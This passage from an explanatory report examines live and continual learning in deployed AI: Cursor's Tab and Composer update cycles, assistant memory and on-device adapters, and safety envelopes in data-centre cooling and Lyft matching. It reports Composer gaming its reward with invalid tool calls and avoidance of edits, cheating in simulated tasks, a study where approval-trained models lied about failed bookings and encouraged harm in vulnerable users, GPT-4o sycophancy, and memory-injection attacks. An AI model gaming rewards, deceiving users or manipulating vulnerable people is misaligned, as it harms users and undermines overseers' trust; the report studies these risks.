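The average is correct only if the recorded actions came from the model being updated. In the blank-line example, showing a suggestion loses 0.15 on average. If a single weight controls how often the model shows one, and the current checkpoint does so half the time, the formula gives a push on that weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.15), or about −0.04. The first 0.5 is the share of recorded cases with a suggestion, and the second reflects how far the current model can still move.

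If the records came from an older checkpoint that showed a suggestion 90% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.9 × 0.5 × (−0.15), or about −0.07. The push would be nearly twice as strong as it should be, so training would overcorrect a fault that earlier updates had already reduced.

Cursor therefore has to release a checkpoint, collect reactions to it, update the weights and release the next one. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain describes no test that a checkpoint must pass before release, though the company may well run one. A bad Tab suggestion does little harm in any case, because the programmer can keep typing.

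*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) points out that Cursor needs fresh data because of the method it chose, so the short cycle doesn't show that programming changes by the hour. A method that could use older data would leave more time for testing.

### What Tab's 28% figure means

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. By these figures, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

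Jain doesn't give the original acceptance rate. If it was 25%, programmers would have accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75. In the same situations, the new model would show 79 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 25 and reject about 54, so the improvement is that they see fewer suggestions they don't want.

Behdin and colleagues cite these results as evidence for agents that never stop learning. But Cursor's comparison, like the tests at Shopee and Meituan, didn't include a frozen copy of the new model. A frozen copy might have done just as well, at least until programmers' habits or tools changed.

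### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer takes on whole tasks, so its mistakes can be more serious than Tab's. Cursor already trained it in simulated coding sessions, but the person giving instructions is harder to simulate than the computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company had begun to train Composer on real sessions as well.

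Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from sessions with the current checkpoint. It turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Each cycle takes about five hours.

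On the ladder, this is a gated update shared among users. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations, which could keep some lessons within one organisation. But each version would have less feedback to learn from and would presumably need its own tests.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, declined to discuss the reward signal and described the live feedback only as signs that a user was happy or sad.

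Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes how Cursor judges its agents in live experiments. One measure, the Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after set intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message to judge whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests that they were, while pasting in an error report suggests that they weren't.

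Similar measures appear in the results for Composer 1.5, which come from a live A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (time spent waiting) | −10.3% |

These improvements are small. If 80 of every 100 edits persisted before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring the number to about 82. Jackson and colleagues don't report error bars, the number of users or the length of the test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change might be due to chance. Shopee's gains were similar in size but better documented.

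### Why most of the training still happens in simulation

Cursor's live training wastes computing power. It uses only data from the current version of the model, so many chips sit idle while users' reactions come in. In simulated training, Cursor keeps its chips busy by also accepting data from slightly older versions and correcting for the difference.

The model also learns less from each live example. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times and compare the results. A real user gives an instruction once, so if the attempt fails, there are no others to compare it with, and Cursor can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was very hard. Jackson and colleagues also describe the live signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data.

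Failed attempts in the product waste customers' time, rather than just computing time as in simulation. The model must therefore be good before live learning starts, or people won't use it enough to provide feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training, told Sequoia Capital that live learning was "the cherry on top".

According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5, after further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. That large gain came with a new model release, while the published gains from Cursor's five-hour cycle of live training are small. The gains aren't directly comparable, because CursorBench and the live A/B test use different scales.

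### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer learned to avoid a bad score without doing the work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or uses the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, which in the formula has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, a real attempt would get a negative reward on average, so Composer learned to make invalid calls instead. Cursor describes Composer as doing this deliberately, but the reward is enough to explain it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

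In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to spot because a good assistant should ask when an instruction is ambiguous. But part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer faced no penalty for code it hadn't written or for asking too many questions. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

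Tab's reward has the same structure. Showing nothing earns zero, so Tab learns to show nothing when its best guess is poor. That is useful in a tool that offers unrequested suggestions. Composer's users, however, have asked for something, so an option that is never penalized lets the model avoid difficult work.

The tests between checkpoints can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose each update reduces the editing rate by 2% and a test compares each checkpoint only with the one before. No single drop would look alarming, but a five-hour cycle allows about 34 updates a week, which would halve the rate.

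### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores data. But they also argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, whereas real users want working code and will object if they don't get it.

Cursor's experience with a later model gives some support for this. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the company removed a feature from a project and had the model rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. A customer who wants a new feature has no deleted version of it to recover, so this form of cheating mostly disappears in real work. Cassano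 told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks that work only there.

But users' reactions didn't prevent either of Composer's two live hacks. When Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, it also discarded the evidence of any annoyance they caused. With the clarifying questions, users' reactions evidently didn't outweigh the advantage of avoiding edits, and Cursor caught the decline through monitoring. Monitoring also exposed the cheating in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks. So the evidence supports close monitoring, in both live use and simulation, more than it supports relying on users.

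The argument also assumes, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves, that the reward "truly captures what users want". Reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Real users make some kinds of cheating pointless, but they can correct a problem only if they notice it and the reward reflects it.

Suppose a program keeps displaying an error message, and an agent hides the message without fixing the cause. The programmer sees that the message is gone and moves on. Because the programmer keeps the edit and doesn't complain, the edit looks like good work by Cursor's measures.

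### What fast feedback misses

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but security flaws can take much longer to appear. An agent might write a login page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The page works when the programmer tries it, so the code stays in the project. Five months later, an attacker types in a database command and copies the customer records.

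By then the Keep Rate has counted that code as a success at every interval, and the five-hour cycle could have produced more than 700 new checkpoints. Even if Cursor learned of the attack, the feedback would concern a checkpoint it had replaced long ago, and the policy gradient needs data from the current one. The method that lets Composer learn quickly makes it poorly suited to learning from consequences that take a long time to appear.

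This is an inference from how the signals work, and Cursor's figures don't show whether live learning has made Composer's code more or less secure. The company could test for known types of flaw before each release, though finding very rare ones would take a great many test cases. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists additional tests for ambiguous requests, following instructions, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions. None specifically tests security, although the code-quality test might catch some flaws.

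Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, and users to judge the finished result instead of each edit. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. However, it will be harder to tell which of hundreds of steps caused a bad result. Cassano expects that Cursor will first shorten its update cycle, but will eventually have to lengthen it for these longer tasks.

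### Cursor since March 2026, and its competitors

It's unclear how much Cursor still relies on live learning. Its May 2026 announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, emphasised simulation, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and didn't mention live updates. In August, the model's product page, which has the same title, still said that Cursor shipped an improved checkpoint several times a day, but this may only have summarised the March post.

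In July, Cursor released a larger model that it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Learning from use this way is slower than the five-hour cycle and closer to scheduled retraining. Cursor said it would continue to offer Composer 2.5.

The same announcement disclosed a problem with CursorBench, one of the tests that Composer's updates had to pass. Cursor had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark, though the company didn't know how large. The March technical report had presented CursorBench as free from this kind of contamination.

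SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* later described a longer training run on tasks that take many hours, again without mentioning updates from live use. The product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

There is little public evidence that other coding assistants do the same. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. Copilot's 2022 filter responded to whether a user had accepted the last suggestion, but that alone doesn't mean its weights changed. The startup Trajectory offers automatic retraining but hasn't published comparable results. Cursor Tab was the only language model among the case studies Behdin and colleagues gathered when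 they looked for successful continual learning in deployed products.

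## How far can a personal assistant learn from its user?

When a programmer deletes a suggestion from the AI code editor Cursor, the deletion reveals something about code that may also help other programmers. But much of what a personal assistant could learn applies to only one person, such as what they eat, how they like their emails to sound, or which relatives they aren't speaking to. Developers can store this information as text, train it into an adapter used only for that person, or train it into the model that everyone shares.

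In late 2026, the large assistants learn about a user by saving text, and OpenAI and Google also retrain their shared models on some conversations. Private adapters, which are small sets of weights trained for one user, are still a research project, although a current phone can train one. Finding a good feedback signal is harder. An assistant can test code by running it, but there is no quick test for advice about a marriage or a diagnosis, so the easiest thing to measure is whether the user liked the answer.

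### One correction in three designs

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I stopped eating meat in March."

| | Text memory | Private adapter | Shared update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the correction goes | A note that the product shows to the model | A small set of weights for this user | The weights that all users share |
| Who gets worse answers if it is wrong | This user | This user | Potentially everyone |
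| How to delete it | Delete the note and the chats behind it | Delete the adapter, or retrain it without the remark | Restore or retrain the whole model |
| Main cost | Extra text to write and process | Training and storage for each user | A training run and a round of tests |
| Status in late 2026 | In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Research | Scheduled retraining |

The shared model is a poor place to store one user's dietary restriction. At best, it would learn from many remarks about such restrictions to respect dietary limits in general.

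### Text memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, mostly saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember something, and these notes went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a later background process that reads across a user's past chats and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. For example, it changes a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore to the past tense once the trip is over. The current version began to reach users on 4 June 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

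With this design, the user who gave up meat doesn't have to ask ChatGPT to remember it, because a passing remark can be enough. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the new version is better at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. The weights don't change, so most of the cost is computing. OpenAI began offering the process to free users only after cutting the computing it needed for them to about a fifth.

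OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a fact from memory to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned it, then check archived chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Text memory is readable in principle, but the page that shows users what ChatGPT remembers is only a summary and can leave things out.

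Claude and Gemini also carry memory between chats. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants should ignore old memories, cites evidence from extracted system prompts, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. This evidence suggests that these products usually give the model a fixed set of memories at the start of every chat. If so, the model receives the note about meat even when the user asks about tax.

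### Private adapters on a phone

An adapter stores the correction in weights instead. As in LiveUpdate, training changes only two small tables and leaves the main model frozen.

Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained such adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro, using an open model with 3 billion weights. They first trained the model on a server, with data from many people, to read a product review and predict how many stars its writer gave. They then trained a second adapter on the phone, using one person's past reviews.

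Training on the phone took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. A history of 405 reviews, at three passes and roughly 530 tokens per example, comes to about 640,000 tokens. At that rate, training would take an hour and fifty minutes and use 26 kilojoules, a little under half of the phone's 55.6-kilojoule battery. The researchers measured a drain of about half a charge. A history of 987 reviews drained the battery before training finished. In a film-tagging task, the typical history had only 36 records, and training took three minutes.

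The adapters improved predictions even when the model could already look up the user's most relevant past records, and they did as well as adapters trained on a server. The phone heated up within minutes and slowed to about half its initial speed. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because iOS blocked it from using the graphics processor in the background.

Other researchers are working on these obstacles. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, run most of the training on the chip that phones already use for AI and pace it to control heat, so that an adapter can train overnight in the background. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, avoid training on the phone by training a shared network once, which then generates a suitable adapter on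 the device from the user's text.

Storage is a problem if the developer keeps the adapters. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared their method with one that uses 4.19 million weights per user. At two bytes per weight, that is about 8.4 megabytes per user, or 4.2 petabytes for 500 million users. ChatGPT had that many weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Sui and colleagues found that adapters trained separately for different users had much in common, so they built a bank of shared components and fitted only eight numbers to each user. The model combines the components according to the user's history and the question. For 500 million users, the fitted numbers would fill about 8 gigabytes. The method beat the private adapters on all 12 measures across six tasks.

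The smaller design may also be safer, because one person's history can change only eight numbers, which limits how far the model can move from tested behavior. However, a fault in the shared components would affect every user.

A user can delete a private adapter completely but can't simply take one remark out of it, because training mixes all the records together. The sure way to remove a remark is to retrain the adapter without it, which on the iPhone could use another half of a full battery charge.

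As far as published work shows, none of this has reached ordinary users. Geyko and colleagues write that the models on today's phones have the same weights for every user and adapt only through text in their input.

### Learning from the next message

Pressing thumbs-up in a chat doesn't immediately change the model's weights, as Transformer explains, but the developer can collect the ratings and train on them later. Many users also show what was wrong with an answer by writing another message, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to learn directly from those messages.

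In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet. The user complains. The researchers then show the same model the question together with the complaint, and compare how likely each token of the original answer is with and without it:

A = log( probability with the complaint / probability without it )

Suppose the model originally gave the token "water" a 30% chance, but gives it 3% with the complaint in its input. The token's score is log(0.03 / 0.30), or about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If "yes" rises from 60% to 90%, it scores about +0.4 and becomes more likely. The scores come from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label the answer as good or bad.

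Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several open models on 14,000 real conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares answers, the win rate of a model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model's win rate rose much more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The conversations were old logs in which OpenAI's models had written the answers, so this was ordinary offline training. The researchers also tested whether a model could keep adapting to one person, but only with simulated users.

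*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also personalises the reward. One of its methods scores answers with a model that has information about the user's long-term history, and this method improved both personalisation and instruction-following.

Both methods optimise for what the user appears to want. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's hidden preferences. This is a good target for the length of an answer, but a worse one when a user wants to hear that they can stop taking their medication.

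### When approval rewards harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained to win users' approval. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the cycle.

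In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded the model for giving it. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Results were similar in larger models, with up to 27 billion weights.

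Most real people would presumably not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

Even a small minority of vulnerable users is enough to reward a model for encouraging only them. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 1 point but lowers everyone else's by 1, encouraging everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96. Encouraging only the vulnerable users changes it by +0.02, so a model that can tell the two groups apart can raise its average slightly without lowering its ratings from other users.

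The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, often showed no change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the test results were no different from the original model's.

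All the users were simulated, and some of their descriptions openly hinted that they were gullible, though the result also held without those hints. Williams and colleagues point out that repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and ethically difficult. The study is strong evidence that this kind of training can produce targeting, but it gives no estimate of how often it would do so in a real product.

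Later research found that the gap between users' approval and their interests also exists outside simulations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs or judgement was rare, but conversations with more of this potential tended to get higher approval ratings.

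### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after the paper by Williams and colleagues, a milder version of the problem appeared in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

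The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes had each looked good separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

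This update was scheduled retraining, with a full round of tests before release. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could decide a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive results. The A/B test measured approval, as did the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval.

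On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's first statement posted on a user forum, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

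### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

OpenAI also wrote that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since looked for such an effect.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible mistake about science, medicine or ethics. They then asked the model a related question, showing it either the whole earlier conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had stored. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer, among the questions it got right without any history.

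| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep memory | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS memory | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 memory | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The effect is modest for science and very large for moral questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The moral questions come from a collection that leaves out controversial norms, so there was broad agreement about the right answers. This weakens the objection that an assistant should respect its user's values.

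The main cause appears to be that the memory systems discard the assistant's corrections. If a user claims that antibiotics cure flu and the assistant explains why they don't, a system may store only the claim and bring it into the next conversation. When the user in the experiment accepted the correction, the system stored that acceptance too, and Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced the problem.

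The conversations were synthetic, and the systems tested are add-ons for developers, not the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people. It also found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the effect varied between models. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) offers a standard way to compare memory systems with a model that has no memory and one that sees everything.

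There is fairly good evidence that stored user profiles can make an assistant agree with its user more, and the evidence is stronger for third-party memory systems than for the memory built into the large assistants. A model that passes a sycophancy test on release day can therefore fail it a month later because of what it has stored about the user.

### Hostile teaching

An assistant can also learn from people who want it to misbehave. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated a user's words, so Tay is a less clear example of corrupted learning than people often assume. But its mistakes were public from the start, and what a few users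 taught it affected what everyone else saw.

An attacker may not even need to talk to a modern assistant to tamper with its memory. Assistants read web pages, documents and emails written by strangers, and any of these can contain text intended to end up in memory. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that such text could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which carried over into later chats. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong et al., 2025) showed that when an agent's users share one store of memories, an ordinary user could plant misleading records there just by asking questions, and that these records could then affect other users' results.

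Keeping memories private stops the second kind of attack from spreading, but the first kind can still succeed. ChatGPT can list the past chats, files and emails that contributed to an answer, which helps a user who suspects a false memory trace where it came from. However, OpenAI warns on its help page that the list may be incomplete.

### Conversations as training data

Information that an assistant remembers about one user can still end up in a shared model. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Business, education and healthcare accounts are excluded by default. Deleting a memory stops ChatGPT from using it in future conversations, but doesn't remove anything a model has already learned from it in training.

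China has gone further towards requiring consent. Its rules on human-like AI services, which cover products such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required providers to let users delete their chat histories. It would also have barred providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. A consent clause like that would rule out relying on a general setting that users have to find and switch off. It would also leave developers with less data, from a less typical group of users.

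Training on the phone avoids much of this, because the conversations never leave the device. A common compromise is for phones to send only their proposed weight changes to a server, but Geyko and colleagues note that others can use those changes to reconstruct the original data.

### Can a private update confine the harm?

The case for private learning is that each mistake affects only one user. If an assistant wrongly decides that someone is vegetarian, or a user teaches it to be abusive, only that person gets the wrong recipes or the abuse. A private adapter can't spread a fault to hundreds of millions of people within two days, as the GPT-4o update did.

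But private learning also removes the other people who might notice a problem. OpenAI found out about GPT-4o within days partly because so many users had the same flattering model. If one person's assistant slowly becomes more flattering, nobody else has a copy to compare it with, and the user may feel that it understands them better. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* makes a related point about memory stored as text. Users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption the system has made about them is much harder to see and can affect every later answer.

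Williams and colleagues expect the harm they found to be worse with private adapters. Their shared model had to identify vulnerable users while still satisfying everyone else, whereas an adapter trained on one vulnerable person's approval only has to satisfy that person. The harm may also reach other people, since some of the simulated users were asking for encouragement to be violent.

The argument for private updates is strongest where the user is a good judge of the result. People know whether they eat meat and whether their emails sound like them, so an assistant can learn a lot about such things, preferably in text they can read. The argument is much weaker for health, relationships and beliefs, where users may approve of responses that are bad for them. An adapter that learned from approval in those areas would need someone other than the user to check it, which conflicts with the main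 attraction of training on the phone, that nobody else can see the data.

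## Which autonomous systems can learn while they operate?

Personal assistants learn largely from their users' approval, and users may approve of bad advice. Some machines can learn from more objective measurements. For example, a thermometer shows whether a cooling plant is keeping a room below its temperature limit, and a simple backup controller can take over before anything overheats.

A controlled autonomous system acts without a person approving each step, but only in a bounded setting and inside a safety envelope. The envelope consists of fixed limits on the system's actions and a non-learning component that enforces them. The part of the system that learns can then change often while the limits stay as the engineers tested them.

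Few autonomous systems learn continuously. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders using software that updates itself as it runs. The best documented cooling controllers retrain once a day, robots improve in rounds of practice with people nearby, and road vehicles use models that don't change while they drive. In general, the more physical damage a mistake could do, the slower and more closely supervised the learning is.

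### How a safety envelope works

Google's data centres provide a well-known example. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and sends the best ones to the cooling equipment. An envelope around such a system works in three steps:

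1. The learner proposes an action.
2. A fixed checker tests the action against the limits, then allows, changes or blocks it.
3. If the checker finds no safe action, or a sensor reading crosses a limit anyway, a fallback controller takes over.

Suppose a server room is at 26 °C and its operators have set a limit of 27 °C. Without cooling, the servers would warm the room by 3 °C in five minutes. Each percentage point of cooling power removes 0.05 °C in that time, so the checker uses this forecast:

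temperature in five minutes = current temperature + 3 − 0.05 × cooling power

To allow for errors, the checker accepts only settings that should keep the room at or below 26.5 °C.

| Learner's proposal | Forecast | Checker's response |
|---|---|---|
| 70% power | 25.5 °C | Allows it |
| 50% power | 26.5 °C | Allows it |
| 30% power | 27.5 °C | Raises it to 50% |

The checker could block the third proposal or raise it to 50%, the smallest change that meets the limit. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes this kind of correction for data centres. A common alternative is to reduce the learner's reward whenever the room gets too hot, but then the learner has to overheat the room several times before it learns to avoid doing so. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, correcting the actions of a learner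 that had first imitated an existing controller led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did, and still saved substantial power.

Suppose someone leaves a door open and the room reaches 27 °C despite the forecast. The fallback controller overrides the learner and runs the cooling at full power. Under the original conditions, this would lower the temperature by 2 °C every five minutes. The fallback controller wastes electricity, but it works without a learned model.

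Google checks each action twice, first against constraints in the AI system and then against separate constraints in the data centre's local control system. If the AI system violates a constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also return the plant to its conventional rules at any time. Google set narrow limits at first, giving up some energy savings for reliability, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

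### What an envelope cannot catch

A checker that tests one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many permitted actions. Suppose the learner in the server room saves electricity by switching a large chiller on and off every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. Each start stays within the temperature limit, but so many starts could wear out the compressor. Engineers can add a minimum running time, but they need to recognize the problem before the compressor fails.

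The limits can also be wrong. Suppose the 27 °C limit applies to the average temperature of ten server racks. If nine racks are at 25 °C and one is at 35 °C, the average is 26 °C and the check passes despite the hot rack. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* notes that some newer cooling research avoids this mistake by checking each rack instead of assuming a uniform temperature.

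The checker's forecast can become outdated too. If dust builds up in the filters, each point of cooling power removes less heat than the formula predicts. A checker that learned could adjust for this, but then somebody would have to check it as well.

### How Lyft values a driver's location

Lyft's software for matching drivers with riders can make a bad match, but it doesn't control the car. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes the software as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn and improve in real time. Work began in early 2020, as the pandemic disrupted the patterns of supply and demand that older methods relied on, and Lyft introduced the algorithm in all its markets in late 2021.

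Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting riders and available drivers, scores each possible pair and finds the set of matches with the highest total. It does this because sending the nearest driver to each rider ignores where the trip will take the driver and can go badly wrong when drivers are scarce. Drivers then travel a long way to each pickup, which leaves even fewer available.

The learned part of the system is an estimate, V, of how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, V for Oakland at 7 am is $225. The score of a trip is roughly:

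score = fare + V at the destination − V at the current location

The full formula also discounts future earnings and allows for cancellations. Suppose the Oakland driver could take a $45 trip to San Francisco, where V will be $200, or a $50 trip to a quiet suburb, where V will be $160. The San Francisco trip scores 45 + 200 − 225 = 20, and the suburban trip scores 50 + 160 − 225 = −15. Lyft prefers the trip with the lower fare because it leaves the driver in a better place to find the next one.

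Each match also changes the estimate. Judging by the San Francisco trip, a driver in Oakland is worth $20 more than Lyft had estimated, so the algorithm moves V a small fraction of the way towards the new figure. If that fraction is 1%, V rises from $225 to $225.20. When a driver sits idle, V falls slightly.

These updates take effect without passing a check first, but the system can only influence which driver picks up which rider, and people can partly inspect what it has learned. Lyft adds up simple factors such as location, time and type of vehicle, and its engineers can draw the resulting values on a map. The engineers considered deep learning too opaque for real-time use in such a critical part of the business.

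The algorithm also quickly replaces what it learned earlier. In Miami, the driver values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to about the previous week's level within days. If each update moves a value 1% of the way towards the right answer, about 300 updates remove 95% of an error. But updates correct errors only if the new data is sound. An early version of the algorithm left out some details of how the marketplace works and recommended poor matches in a nontrivial number of cases.

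### Switchback tests and the $30 million

Lyft couldn't evaluate the new algorithm with an ordinary A/B test. If it had used the algorithm for half the riders in a city, both halves would have shared the same drivers. Better-positioned drivers would have helped riders in the control group too, which would have hidden part of the algorithm's benefit.

Instead, Lyft ran switchback tests, which alternate two algorithms over time in the same market. In a simplified version, a coin toss decides whether Chicago uses the new or the old algorithm from midnight to 1 am on Monday, and the other runs from 1 am to 2 am. The following week reverses the order, so each algorithm gets one turn at every hour of the week. Other cities get their own random schedules. Lyft discarded data from around each switch, when the effects of both algorithms overlapped.

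One-hour blocks were too short because most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour blocks but only 42 four-hour ones, so getting a reliable result takes longer.

The month-long tests covered all of Lyft's cities. The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used these results and its internal models to estimate additional revenue of more than $30 million a year, or about 1% of the roughly $3.2 billion it took in during 2021.

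This is better evidence than most companies have published, but it doesn't isolate the value of learning live. The control was Lyft's older algorithm, which didn't consider drivers' future earnings. DiDi, a Chinese competitor, had already used driver values learned offline and left unchanged for long periods. If Lyft had compared live learning with a version retrained weekly, the difference might have been much smaller. Switchback tests can also miss slow effects, such as drivers changing their working hours over several months.

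### Did the cooling systems learn live?

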